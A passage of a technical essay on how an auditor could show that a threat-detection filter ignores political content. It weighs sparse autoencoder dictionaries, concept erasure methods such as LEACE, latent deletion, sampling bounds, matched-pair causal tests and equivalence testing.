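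Agreement among dictionaries is weaker evidence because dictionaries trained on the same messages with the same objective tend to miss the same rare concepts. If each of five dictionaries had a 30% chance of missing the relevant latent, all five would miss it only 0.24% of the time if their misses were independent, but shared misses make this more likely. Peng and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on different collections shared 26% to 59% of their directions, so training on a second collection could reveal latents that the first did not.

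### Assumptions in the design

Some concepts may be missing because of the SAE's design. Hindupur and colleagues (2025) argue that each type of SAE implicitly assumes a particular geometry of concepts and can miss concepts that don't fit it. For example, if an embedding model puts left-wing, centrist and right-wing messages along a line, a single ReLU latent can't separate the centrist messages from both other groups, because its boundary is flat.

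An SAE that keeps the k largest activations has a different limitation. Its encoder typically computes W(x − b), where x is the embedding and b is a fixed center, and then ranks the results. Doubling x − b doubles every result and leaves the ranking unchanged. If mild and extreme political messages lie in the same direction from b but at different distances, the same latents are active on both, so an auditor who looks only at which latents are active can't tell them apart.

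Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat every method of finding concepts as a guess about how concepts produce the vectors we observe. They show that more data can't always correct a wrong guess. Adapting one of their examples, suppose half of all embeddings are of type U and half are of type V. One explanation is that two concepts are equally common and each always produces its own type. Another is that "politics" accounts for a quarter of messages and always produces V, while "everything else" produces U two thirds of the time and V one third, which also gives half U and half V. Under the first explanation, every V message has the same concept, but under the second, only half of them are political. An auditor couldn't tell which explanation is right from unlabelled embeddings, however many they had.

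Squires and Ravikumar give conditions under which the assumptions leave only one possible answer. That answer is still only as reliable as the assumptions.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

Researchers usually use a set of tests called SAEBench to compare dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six of its measures by repeating them with new seeds, tracking them during training, and checking them against the ground truth on artificial data.

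Two benchmarks did badly. One was Targeted Probe Perturbation, the ablation test that an auditor might adapt to check the political latents. Its score for a single SAE had a standard deviation of 23% of the mean across five seeds when 50 latents were ablated. Its score had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely the dictionary's directions matched the true ones when 10 were ablated. An auditor can still ablate political latents to learn what they do in a particular filter, but a high score on this benchmark isn't evidence that the dictionary is good.

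The other was spurious correlation removal, which tests whether ablating latents can remove a misleading cue from a classifier. It ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 latents ablated, the benchmark's scores had a correlation of −0.64 with the true match, so better dictionaries tended to score worse. Brzozowski and Chung use this benchmark to support aligned training, so that part of their evidence is weak.

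Even the most reliable measure, a version of sparse probing that trains a simple classifier on a few latents, can make a dictionary look better than it is. In the artificial tests, classifiers using 16 latents were more than 99% accurate for nearly every trained SAE, but the average cosine between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79. So an auditor who can identify political messages almost perfectly from 16 latents can't assume that those latents have the right directions, or that their weights in the filter mean what their labels suggest.

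Chanin did not audit the absorption measure, because it detects one specific fault. The measure's ablation and projection versions can disagree. If two latents each supply 45% of the concept's direction and have equal ablation effects, the projection version counts absorption because its threshold is 40%. The ablation version does not, because neither latent has a larger effect than the other. If ten latents supply 10% each, neither version counts absorption, although the general latent is off. A reported rate of zero could therefore mean only that the absorption was spread across many latents.

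### Could a dictionary show that it is complete?

On the optimistic view, auditors will be able to check a dictionary's coverage. If Peng and colleagues are right about atoms, and a dictionary contained all of them with the correct directions, every embedding would be an exact sum of known atoms, with no residual. An auditor of a linear head could then compute the head's weight on each atom and read the labels of those that matter. The auditor would have to check a long but finite list instead of every possible message. People would still have to decide which atoms count as political, but they could argue about specific entries.

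An auditor can also check for progress without labels by measuring the residual on the platform's messages, seeing whether larger dictionaries keep adding new concepts, and comparing independent runs. For common categories, good results on these checks could make a serious gap much less likely.

The opposing view is that no dictionary trained without labels can certify its own completeness, and I think this is more convincing for a claim of "never". Each of those signs can appear even when there is a gap. Full absorption can leave no residual, a larger dictionary can still lack a rare concept, and independent runs can produce the same mistake. Lamsiyah and colleagues also note that a latent's recurrence across runs doesn't validate its meaning.

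Labelled messages can reveal some of these gaps, but they can't rule out the rest.

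## Building the filter so that it cannot use the category

An operator could build a filter that has no access to politics instead of auditing a finished one. The operator could use erasure, which changes every embedding before it reaches the head, or give the head only the named latents of a dictionary after deleting the political ones. Both methods have an exact guarantee, but it is narrower than "the filter cannot use politics".

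### Erasing the category from the embedding

Erasure starts from a labelled sample. Let μ be the average embedding in the sample, and let v be the average political embedding minus the average of the others. The operator subtracts some amount of v from each embedding:

r(x) = x − (u·(x − μ))v

The fixed vector u determines how much of v to subtract from each embedding. If u·v = 1, erasure changes the difference between the two averages from v to v − (u·v)v = 0, so political and other messages then have the same average embedding.

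Many vectors u meet this condition. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derive the choice that changes the embeddings least, as measured by the average squared distance. For a yes-or-no category, their formula reduces to

u = Σ⁻¹v / (v·Σ⁻¹v)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a = ±1 records whether a message is angry, z = ±1 records whether it is political, the two are independent, and the embedding is (a, a + z). The two averages differ only in the second coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero would make them equal, at the cost of an average squared change of 2. LEACE works out z from the difference between the coordinates and subtracts only that, which leaves (a, a) and costs 1.

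Belrose and colleagues prove that the following conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the category has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy. This is called linear guardedness.
- Political and other messages have the same average embedding.
- Every coordinate of the embedding has zero covariance with the category.
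- Every linear predictor has "statistical parity" between political and other messages.

The step from equal averages to parity takes one line. If E[· | C = 1] is the average over political messages, then

E[s | C = 1] = w·E[x | C = 1] + b = w·E[x | C = 0] + b = E[s | C = 0]

So "parity" in the theorem means equal average scores. It doesn't imply equal flag rates, because a filter compares each score with a threshold, and that step isn't linear.

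Suppose half of the political messages support the government and score +1, half support the opposition and score −1, and all other messages score 0. Political messages average 0, just like the rest, so every condition on the list holds for this score. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags exactly the messages that support the government.

A bound on flag rates needs a condition on accuracy, such as one that Ravfogel and colleagues study. Take a sample with equal numbers of political and other messages, and suppose that no linear classifier, at any threshold, can tell them apart with an accuracy above ½ + ε. The filter is itself such a classifier. If we treat each flag as a guess that the message is political, the accuracy of these guesses is

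½ + (f₁ − f₀)/2

where f₁ and f₀ are the flag rates for political and other messages. The flag rates can therefore differ by at most 2ε. In the example with the two parties, the best accuracy is 75%, so ε is 0.25 and the bound is 0.5, which is exactly the gap.

This bound certifies approximate parity but is of little use for a threat filter. If the filter flags 1 in 1,000 ordinary messages, even ε = 0.01 would allow it to flag 21 in 1,000 political ones. The auditor would also need to know the best accuracy that any linear classifier could reach, and training a few classifiers gives only a lower limit on that.

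Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with profession and gender. After they erased gender from the embeddings of the language model BERT, new logistic regression classifiers predicted gender no better than chance. Erasure lowered the accuracy of a profession classifier from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

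Refitting the profession classifier to the erased embeddings raised its accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158, about 80% of the original. An operator who erases politics and then trains the threat head should expect a result closer to this refitted one, because the head can learn to use whatever useful differences between the groups remain.

### Heads that can still recover politics

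Equal averages don't prevent a nonlinear head from using the category. In the example with the two parties, political messages score +1 or −1 and all others score 0, so the absolute value of the score identifies politics perfectly. A neural network with two ReLU units can compute that absolute value as ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s), where s is the score.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, used LEACE to erase attributes from four models' embeddings of celebrity photographs, then trained classifiers to recover the attributes. On the photographs used to fit the erasure, a linear classifier had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear classifiers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model, because the average embeddings with and without the attribute no longer matched exactly. Small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.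 Text embeddings might give different numbers, but LEACE offers no protection against small neural networks there either.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier while preserving the rest of the embedding, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They point out that, in the worst case, an embedding could contain the category in encrypted form. An eraser would then have to break the encryption before it could remove the category.

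A linear head can also reveal politics if it chooses among more than two actions. Suppose political messages have embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), each half of the time, while other messages have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0). The platform uses four linear scores and takes the action with the highest one:

| Action | Score | Messages that receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | x₁ + x₂ | Political, at (1, 1) |
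| Remove | −x₁ − x₂ | Political, at (−1, −1) |
| Add a warning | x₁ − x₂ | Other, at (1, −1) |
| Send to a reviewer | −x₁ + x₂ | Other, at (−1, 1) |

The action then shows whether a message was political, even though no linear predictor could do better than a constant guess. Two ordinary filters on the same embedding can together reveal the category too. If one flags x₁ > 0 and the other flags x₂ > 0, the message is political exactly when both flag it or neither does.

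Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of such regions. In their experiments on Bias in Bios, they erased gender with an older linear method and then searched for classifiers that would still reveal it. Classifiers with four to eight outputs recovered almost all the information about gender. Two-way classifiers trained to tell professions apart revealed much less. A yes-or-no threat filter is therefore a favorable case for erasure, but an operator who later adds a "warn" option would have to reassess the claim.

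### When political messages contain more threats

Making average scores equal overall can make them unequal among messages of the same kind. Suppose that being a threat adds d to the average score, for political and other messages alike. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average scores of harmless political messages and harmless other messages, and let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of threats in the two groups. The groups' overall averages are m₁ + π₁d and m₀ + π₀d. Erasure makes these equal, so

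m₁ − m₀ = −(π₁ − π₀)d

Suppose threats are more common among political messages, and a filter that detects threats gives political and other messages the same average score. Then harmless political messages must score lower on average than other harmless messages, and political threats must score lower than other threats. He and colleagues prove more generally that when the task and the category are associated, a linear score that is informative about the task cannot have equal averages across categories both overall and within each task label.

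The size of the effect depends on the sample. On a platform where 2 in 1,000 political messages and 1 in 1,000 others are threats, with d = 4, the forced difference is only 0.004. But because threats are so rare, an operator might add more of them to the training sample. If 60% of the political messages in the sample are threats, compared with 20% of the others, the difference is 1.6. If an average threat to a dentist scores 3.0, an average threat to a senator then scores 1.4 and passes a filter with a threshold of 2.2. Given whether a message is a threat, its score now depends on whether it is political, although it might not have before the erasure.

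He and colleagues found this pattern in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They imagined a hospital that shares embeddings so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, because a tube would reveal past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

After LEACE erased the tube, the AUROC of a linear detector for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and the detector performed worse on treated patients than on untreated ones. The erasure also failed to hide the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Attackers who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870. For attackers restricted to logistic regression, the AUROC fell from 0.822 to 0.606.

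Two common checks missed this leak. A linear probe on the data used to fit the erasure had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. An attack on the pooled images reached 0.804, which looked harmless because predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone gives 0.886. An auditor of the threat filter should therefore also test for politics separately among threats and among harmless messages.

He and colleagues propose a variant that makes the averages equal within each diagnosis instead of overall. It left about as much leakage among patients with the same diagnosis (0.767), but the collapsed-lung detector recovered to 0.865. For a filter, this variant fits a claim of conditional independence better than LEACE does. It still controls only averages, and it allows political messages to score higher overall if they contain more threats.

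Another variant, SPLINCE, protects information about the task by also requiring that erasure leave the covariance between the embedding and the task label unchanged. It appears under the name SPLICE in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025). In the notation above, if g is the covariance between x and the threat label, u must satisfy u·g = 0 as well as u·v = 1. This is impossible if g and v point along the same line.

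In one test that resembles the threat filter, they erased language (English, German or French) from text embeddings and trained a classifier to detect toxic comments. As they strengthened the association between toxicity and one language, SPLINCE preserved more accuracy than LEACE, including for the worst-affected combination of language and toxicity.

That advantage depends on how the operator trains the head. Holstege and colleagues prove that if an operator refits a linear head without regularization (a penalty on large weights), any two projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions. LEACE and SPLINCE both remove v, so they then produce the same filter. SPLINCE can produce a different filter if the operator keeps the old head or regularizes the new one. In either case, the only thing SPLINCE guarantees about politics is equal average scores, and He and colleagues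 show that it has the same conflict within task labels.

### Probes that find the wrong direction

Some older erasure methods repeatedly train a probe for the category and remove the direction it uses, rather than comparing averages. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a probe may use other features even when the category's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

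This can happen with just four messages, each with one coordinate for threat and a second for politics. A probe that uses only politics separates political messages from the others with a margin of 1, the distance from its boundary to the nearest message. A probe along (1, 1), which weights threat and politics equally, has a margin of √2, or about 1.41. Training that maximizes the margin therefore produces the mixed probe, and logistic regression tends toward the same solution on linearly separable data.

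Suppose the operator removes the direction (1, 1) from every embedding, and the filter's head reads only the threat coordinate:

| Message | Embedding | Threat score before | Threat score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political threat | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless political message | (−1, 3) | −1 | −2 |
| Other threat | (1, −3) | 1 | 2 |
| Other harmless message | (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 |

Before the erasure, politics had no effect on the filter's score. Afterwards, every political message scores 2 less than an equally threatening message about something else. LEACE would not have caused this problem here, because the averages of the two groups, (0, 2) and (0, −2), differ only in politics. If threats had been more common among the political messages, the difference would also have included some of the threat direction.

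Kumar and colleagues saw similar failures on real text. They started with classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, and probe-based removal either made them use it or reduced their accuracy. As the concept became more strongly correlated with the task, the method removed more of the information the classifier needed, until the classifier was guessing at random. Training the embedding model against a probe, another common approach, left much of the concept in the embeddings.

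These results also apply when an auditor uses erasure as a test. If removing a "politics" direction changes the threat scores, the reason may only be that the removal also erased information about threats. The same caution applies to using a linear probe to search a dictionary for absorbing latents, because the probe's direction may include features that merely accompany politics.

The measured effect also depends on the erasure method. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. Its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method that also guarantees equal averages. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. Using only the older method would have made the model look much more dependent on parts of speech than LEACE did.

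### Reading only named latents

With a dictionary, the operator can discard the embedding and train a head on the activations of the latents that aren't on the political list, P:

s = b + Σ_{i ∉ P} βᵢaᵢ

Neither the residual nor the activation of any latent in P can affect this score. In the argument from the dictionary, the auditor had to show that the political latents had no effect and that the residual contained nothing political. Here the operator's design makes both steps unnecessary, so the auditor only has to examine the remaining latents.

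Dugan and colleagues rebuilt a detector of AI-written text from SAE latents in this way, but they deleted latents with unreliable descriptions rather than latents for a topic. The rebuilt detector did almost as well as the original on familiar texts. It may do worse by a larger margin on unfamiliar texts, as did the probes that Smith and colleagues trained on SAE reconstructions, which also leave out the residual.

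Splitting, merging and absorption all allow politics to affect this filter. If the dictionary has a "political" latent along p and a "protest" latent along p + c, the head can still use the second after the first is deleted. A latent for crowds that is also active on marches would survive because its name isn't political. Training could give either remaining latent a large weight if the labelled threats included many angry messages about demonstrations.

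Politics can affect the score even if every latent is perfectly specific. Suppose the dictionary keeps only the two largest activations, and a message would activate "elections" at 3, "anger" at 2 and "threat" at 1.5. The dictionary keeps "elections" and "anger", the operator then deletes "elections", and the head receives only "anger". If the same message had no election content, the dictionary would have kept both "anger" and "threat". The operator can avoid this by deleting the political latents before the dictionary selects the largest activations.

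Running LEACE on the embeddings first doesn't solve the problem, because the dictionary's encoder is nonlinear. In the two-party example, one latent could be active at +1 and another at −1. Their activations would sum to 1 for every political message and 0 for all others, so a linear head on these latents could detect politics. The operator could apply LEACE to the activations instead, but that would only make their averages equal for political and other messages.

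A safer design is to start with an empty list and add only the latents that the filter needs, such as those for violence, weapons and someone's home address. This leaves out political latents that nobody has identified. The operator can also examine each of perhaps 50 latents closely, including on messages that activate it weakly, which isn't practical for thousands. With fewer latents, the filter will probably miss more threats. A latent for violence may also still respond more strongly to "We will bury them at the polls" than to an equally harmless message about gardening.

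### How well deletion works in practice

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, tested whether deleting latents can stop a classifier from using a category. In one version, they trained a linear classifier on Bias in Bios biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so it could rely on profession, gender or both. They then tested it on a set with equal numbers of all four combinations of profession and gender.

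Half of the biographies in the balanced set don't follow the training data's pairing of gender and profession. For those biographies, the classifier's answer can be right about gender or profession, but not both. Its accuracies for the two can therefore average at most 75%, and a classifier that gets every profession right gets exactly half of the genders right.

To find the latents to delete, Karvonen and colleagues ranked them by the size of

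(dᵢ·q) × (average activation on one group − average activation on the other)

where q is the weight vector of a linear probe. One approach used a probe for gender. Another used the biased classifier itself and had a language model exclude latents related to profession. They set the chosen latents to zero and applied the classifier to the SAE's output, so the residual played no part. The score for an SAE is

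(accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained for the intended task − accuracy before)

A score of 1 means that deletion repaired the classifier completely. The table gives the accuracies for the best SAE in each case. Karvonen and colleagues removed gender from classifiers on Pythia-70M, a small language model. For Gemma-2-2B, they removed profession and treated gender as the intended task, because the classifiers on that model relied mostly on profession.

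| Model and professions | Accuracy for the removed category | Accuracy for the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professors and nurses | 0.77 → 0.52 | 0.72 → 0.91 |
| Pythia-70M, architects and journalists | 0.86 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professors and nurses | 0.86 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architects and journalists | 0.80 → 0.55 | 0.69 → 0.94 |

Deletion clearly changed what these classifiers relied on. The change was nearly complete for Pythia-70M, but in one of the Gemma-2-2B cases the classifier still depended substantially on profession. These are the best results from many SAEs, and identifying them required labelled, balanced data. An operator without such data, who chose which latents to delete by reading their names, might do worse.

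*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes the test as "spurious correlation removal", with between 5 and 500 latents deleted. Chanin found that the resulting scores are a poor guide to which dictionary is best, but the accuracies in the table still show how deletion affected these particular classifiers.

The results for LEACE and for deletion both include biographies from Bias in Bios, but they come from different models and test different things. Belrose and colleagues trained new gender classifiers after applying LEACE, and these did no better than chance. The table shows the old classifier's accuracies after deletion, so a new classifier might still be able to predict gender from the remaining latents. LEACE therefore passed a harder test against linear classifiers.

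An operator who plans to retrain the threat filter should run that harder test on the remaining latents by training new classifiers to predict politics from them. The classifiers will probably succeed, because latents for taxes, strikes and angry slogans all help predict politics. This would show that a retrained head could learn to use politics, but not that the current head does.

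## Testing the filter on examples, and testing the test

An auditor can also test the filter directly by running it on harmless political messages and counting how many it flags. The messages must be harmless because a correct threat filter would flag a political message that threatens to shoot a senator. This test works for any kind of head and needs neither the filter's weights nor a dictionary. A single flag shows that the filter sometimes removes harmless political speech. If the filter flags none of the messages, the auditor can only put an upper limit on how often it removes such speech.

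### What a clean sample shows

Let p be the share of harmless political messages that the filter flags. If the auditor draws n of them at random, the filter flags none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely this becomes. The standard 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

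With 3,000 messages and no flags, the upper limit on the rate of wrong flags is 0.1%. On a platform that carries 10 million harmless political messages a day, the filter could still wrongly flag 10,000 of them. The auditor needs about 3 million messages without a flag to bring the limit down to one in a million. No sample can bring it to zero, so a claim that the filter never flags such messages needs other evidence, such as a proof that covers every embedding in a region.

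The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such samples would be clean. This guarantee no longer holds if the operator fits the filter to the sample. Suppose the filter flags one of the 3,000 messages, the operator retrains the filter until that message passes, and the auditor runs the same 3,000 again. A clean result on this second run would not support the limit.

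The formula also assumes independent random draws from the messages the claim covers. Suppose the auditor picks 300 users at random and takes ten messages from each. One user's messages tend to resemble each other, and in the worst case the filter treats all ten alike. The 3,000 messages then provide no more information than 300 independent ones would, and the limit rises to 1%. If the auditor samples leaflets from party websites instead, no formula can correct for the difference between those leaflets and most users' messages.

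Labelling mistakes also affect the limit, and leaving out relevant messages can raise it much more than including irrelevant ones. If a tenth of the 3,000 messages aren't political, the auditor has 2,700 relevant messages and the limit rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%. But if the labellers overlook 5% of all harmless political messages, those messages never enter the sample. The filter could flag every one of them, and the overall rate could be as high as 5.1%. Such oversights are unlikely to be random. A labeller who takes "We will bury them at the polls" for a threat will leave it out of the sample, and the filter may well make the same mistake.

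Reading messages is expensive and running the filter is cheap, so the auditor can save effort by reading only messages that the filter flags. Writing H for "harmless and political", Bayes' rule gives

P(flagged | H) = P(H | flagged) × P(flagged) / P(H)

Suppose the filter flags 1 in 1,000 of last month's messages, and a small random sample shows that about one in ten is harmless and political. The auditor reads 3,000 random flagged messages and finds no harmless political ones. At most 0.1% of flagged messages are then harmless and political, so the filter flags at most 0.001 × 0.001 / 0.1, or 1 in 100,000, of the harmless political messages. This limit is 100 times lower than the one from reading 3,000 political messages. The labellers should also read unflagged messages, mixed in with the flagged ones and not marked as such, because knowing that a message was flagged may lead them to see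 a threat in it.

### Using latents to choose what to read

Random samples often miss rare faults. Suppose the filter flags every message about hunting laws because they mention guns and killing, and such messages make up 0.1% of harmless political messages. A random sample of 1,000 harmless political messages has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including none about hunting laws.

If the dictionary has a latent for hunting, the auditor can draw messages that activate it. Even if only half of those messages are about hunting laws, a sample of ten would miss the fault with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The auditor doesn't know in advance which latent to try, but can draw ten messages for each of 300 latents, or 3,000 in total. A random sample of that size would miss the fault about 5% of the time.

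A search like this is good at finding faults but gives weak evidence that the overall flag rate is low. If none of ten messages from one latent is flagged, the flag rate among that latent's messages could still be as high as 26%. If the latent is active on 30% of harmless political messages, those messages alone could produce an overall flag rate of almost 8%. The auditor therefore needs the random sample as well. Reading some messages that the dictionary reconstructs badly also makes sense, since they may include a subcategory that has no latent.

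Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar use for SAEs in *Position*, arguing that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts and often do worse than simpler methods at acting on known ones. Most of their poor results come from tasks where researchers named the concept at the start. In one set of 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers on SAE latents did no better than classifiers on the model's own activations. In a comparison covering 500 concepts, four simpler methods, including asking a language model whether the concept was present, detected the concepts better than an SAE did. Part of the explanation is that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations.

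SAEs have done better when the researchers' goal is to find concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a study of which headlines attract readers. The researchers trained an SAE on headline embeddings, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model name them. Each name became a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention protests get more clicks". More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

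An auditor could follow the same steps with the filter's score in place of engagement, using only harmless political messages. Politics is a known concept, so the auditor should identify political messages with human labels or an ordinary classifier. The auditor doesn't yet know which kinds of political message the filter flags. Simpler methods may find such patterns just as well, so the auditor may not need an SAE even for this.

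Once researchers have used a latent to identify a concept, they can label data for that concept directly and stop using the latent's activations. If the "hunting" latent misses half the messages about hunting or has the wrong name, they will see this in the labelled sample. Splitting, merging and absorption therefore matter much less here than in the argument from the dictionary, because a bad latent mostly just wastes some of the auditor's reading time.

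But this check applies only to concepts that the dictionary suggests. If no latent leads the auditor to the messages about hunting laws, the auditor has nothing to label or correct. Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think the most important problems concern known concepts. Certifying that a filter is blind to politics is a problem about a known concept.

### When the auditor already suspects something

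Sometimes the auditor can guess where the filter will go wrong. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) studied three public classifiers for abusive language. They suspected that the classifiers treated negative emotion about a protected group as sufficient to label a sentence abusive.

Nejadgholi and colleagues tested this with 140 hateful sentences that call a group disgusting or vile, and 140 harmless ones that object to such language, such as "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting." All three classifiers flagged most sentences of both kinds over a wide range of thresholds. To measure the error, they averaged each classifier's accuracy over all thresholds and subtracted the result from 1. The classifiers scored 0.40, 0.41 and 0.50. The worst of them did no better than a classifier that gives the same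 scores to harmless and hateful sentences, which would also get 0.50 on a balanced set like this one.

People who write about discrimination against them often have to repeat or describe abuse, so these mistakes can affect the groups that the classifiers should protect. A threat filter could easily have the same fault. An auditor should test it on messages that condemn or report violence against politicians, such as "Whoever threatened the mayor should be ashamed".

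Writing and labelling such sets takes work, so Nejadgholi and colleagues also tried TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which doesn't need one. TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate embeddings of concept examples from embeddings of random texts, and takes the direction v perpendicular to the boundary. The usual TCAV score is the share of inputs for which a small step along v raises the score of the classifier being tested. They added a second measure that also accounts for how much the score rises, and report that the two measures led to similar conclusions about the three classifiers as the test set did.

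With a linear head, a step along v changes the score at the rate w·v for every message. The usual TCAV score for a given direction v is therefore either 0 or 1, however small w·v is, so an auditor should also check the size of w·v. The direction v can also include features that merely accompany the concept, as with the probes in the previous section.

### Matched pairs and the causal concept effect

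A higher average score on political messages doesn't show that politics raised it, because political messages may also be angrier. To separate the two, the auditor can compare matched pairs that differ only in the category. The causal concept effect, as Goyal and colleagues define it, is

E[s | do(C = 1)] − E[s | do(C = 0)]

where do(C = 1) means making a message political while leaving everything else about it alone. This differs from selecting messages that are already political. With good pairs, the auditor can estimate the effect as the average of s(m₁) − s(m₀).

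Goyal and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of a single colored bar. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones and controlled how often each kind was red in training. They could also recolor any bar and measure the true effect of color on the network's output. They compared this effect with two estimates that used a generative model. For the first, the model generated pairs of pictures with different bar colors. For the second, it generated only a recolored counterpart to a real picture.

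| Share of red bars (horizontal, vertical) | True effect | Both pictures generated | One real, one generated | Average difference between colors | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99%, 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the network ignores color, but TCAV and the difference in averages both suggest that it uses color. An operator with a blind filter could fail an audit that relied on either. The last row shows the opposite mistake, which is worse for our purposes. Color has an effect of 0.39, but one estimate is 0.04, which an auditor could easily take for blindness.

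The same could happen with text if the auditor uses a language model to rewrite political messages as non-political ones. If the rewrites keep most of the politics, the scores will barely change, even if the filter depends heavily on politics.

Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on the estimate. The first measures the effect of the true label, which must be large. On colored pictures of digits, it was 0.152, and they expected it to be near the maximum of 0.2. The second measures the effect of a random dummy feature added to half the pictures, which should be zero. It was 0.003. For the threat filter, the auditor could check that adding a real threat to a message raises its score, and that rewording a message without changing its topic hardly changes the score. Goyal and colleagues warn that passing these checks doesn't show that an estimate is correct, but failing them suggests that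 it is badly wrong.

The auditor should also look at individual pairs, because increases and decreases can cancel out in the average. The counting formula applies here too. If the decision changes in none of 3,000 random pairs, it changes in at most 0.1% of pairs produced the same way.

### Failing to find a dependence

Teneggi and Sulam offer a statistical test for conditional independence that doesn't need pairs. They represent each concept by a direction in embedding space and measure how much of that concept an embedding contains. For the threat filter, the test would check whether the amount of "politics" helps predict the score once we know the amounts of other concepts, such as violence and anger.

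The test replaces the amount of politics in each message with a fake value, drawn at random from the values typical of messages with the same amounts of the other concepts. If the score depends on politics given those other concepts, the real combinations of score and concepts will have a pattern that the fake ones lack; otherwise, nobody can tell them apart.

Teneggi and Sulam turn this into a betting game. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new message that the real combination will look different from the fake one. After message t, the wealth is

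Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + vₜκₜ)

where vₜ is the share of the wealth at stake and κₜ is the payoff, between −1 and 1. If there is no dependence, the game is fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore declare a dependence at the 5% level as soon as the wealth reaches 20. A strong dependence shows up after few messages and a weak one takes longer.

This guarantee limits how often the test reports a dependence that doesn't exist. It does not limit how often the test misses a real one, which is the error that matters for a claim of blindness. The wealth may stay below 20 because there is no dependence, because the sample is too small, because the bettor is looking for the wrong pattern, or because the "politics" direction measures politics poorly.

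To support independence, the auditor has to use an equivalence test. They start by assuming that the dependence is at least as large as a stated margin, then look for evidence that it is smaller. For flag rates, they usually compute a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that it lies entirely within the margin.

Suppose the auditor chooses a margin of 5 flags per 10,000 messages and compares harmless political messages with other harmless messages:

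| Messages in each group | Flags (political, other) | Difference per 10,000 | 90% interval per 10,000 | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10, 10 | 0 | −7.4 to 7.4 | No |
| 100,000 | 110, 100 | 1 | −1.4 to 3.4 | Yes |

An ordinary test finds no significant difference in either sample. The smaller sample has identical flag counts, but it can't rule out a difference of 7 per 10,000. The larger sample has a small difference but still supports the claim, because it rules out any difference above 3.4 per 10,000.

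The auditor has to choose the margin before seeing the results, and the choice is partly a question of policy. In this example, the filter flags about 10 harmless messages in 10,000, so a margin of 5 would let a filter pass even if it wrongly flagged political messages 50% more often than others. For conditional independence, the filter has to pass the same test within each group of comparable messages, which requires many more messages.

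### Would the audit have noticed?

An audit that finds nothing is more informative if we know what it would have found in a faulty filter. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on three kinds of explanation method, using image classifiers in which they had planted faults.

One classifier estimated age from X-rays of hands. The researchers added a hospital tag to the training images of all children before puberty, so the classifier learned to rely on the tag. In other versions, they used stripes or a blurred background as the signal instead. They confirmed each fault by adding the signal to new images that the classifier had assigned to another age group. They counted a classifier as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the group that had carried the signal in training,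 and as normal if fewer than 10% switched, whichever signal was added. They did the same with X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs.

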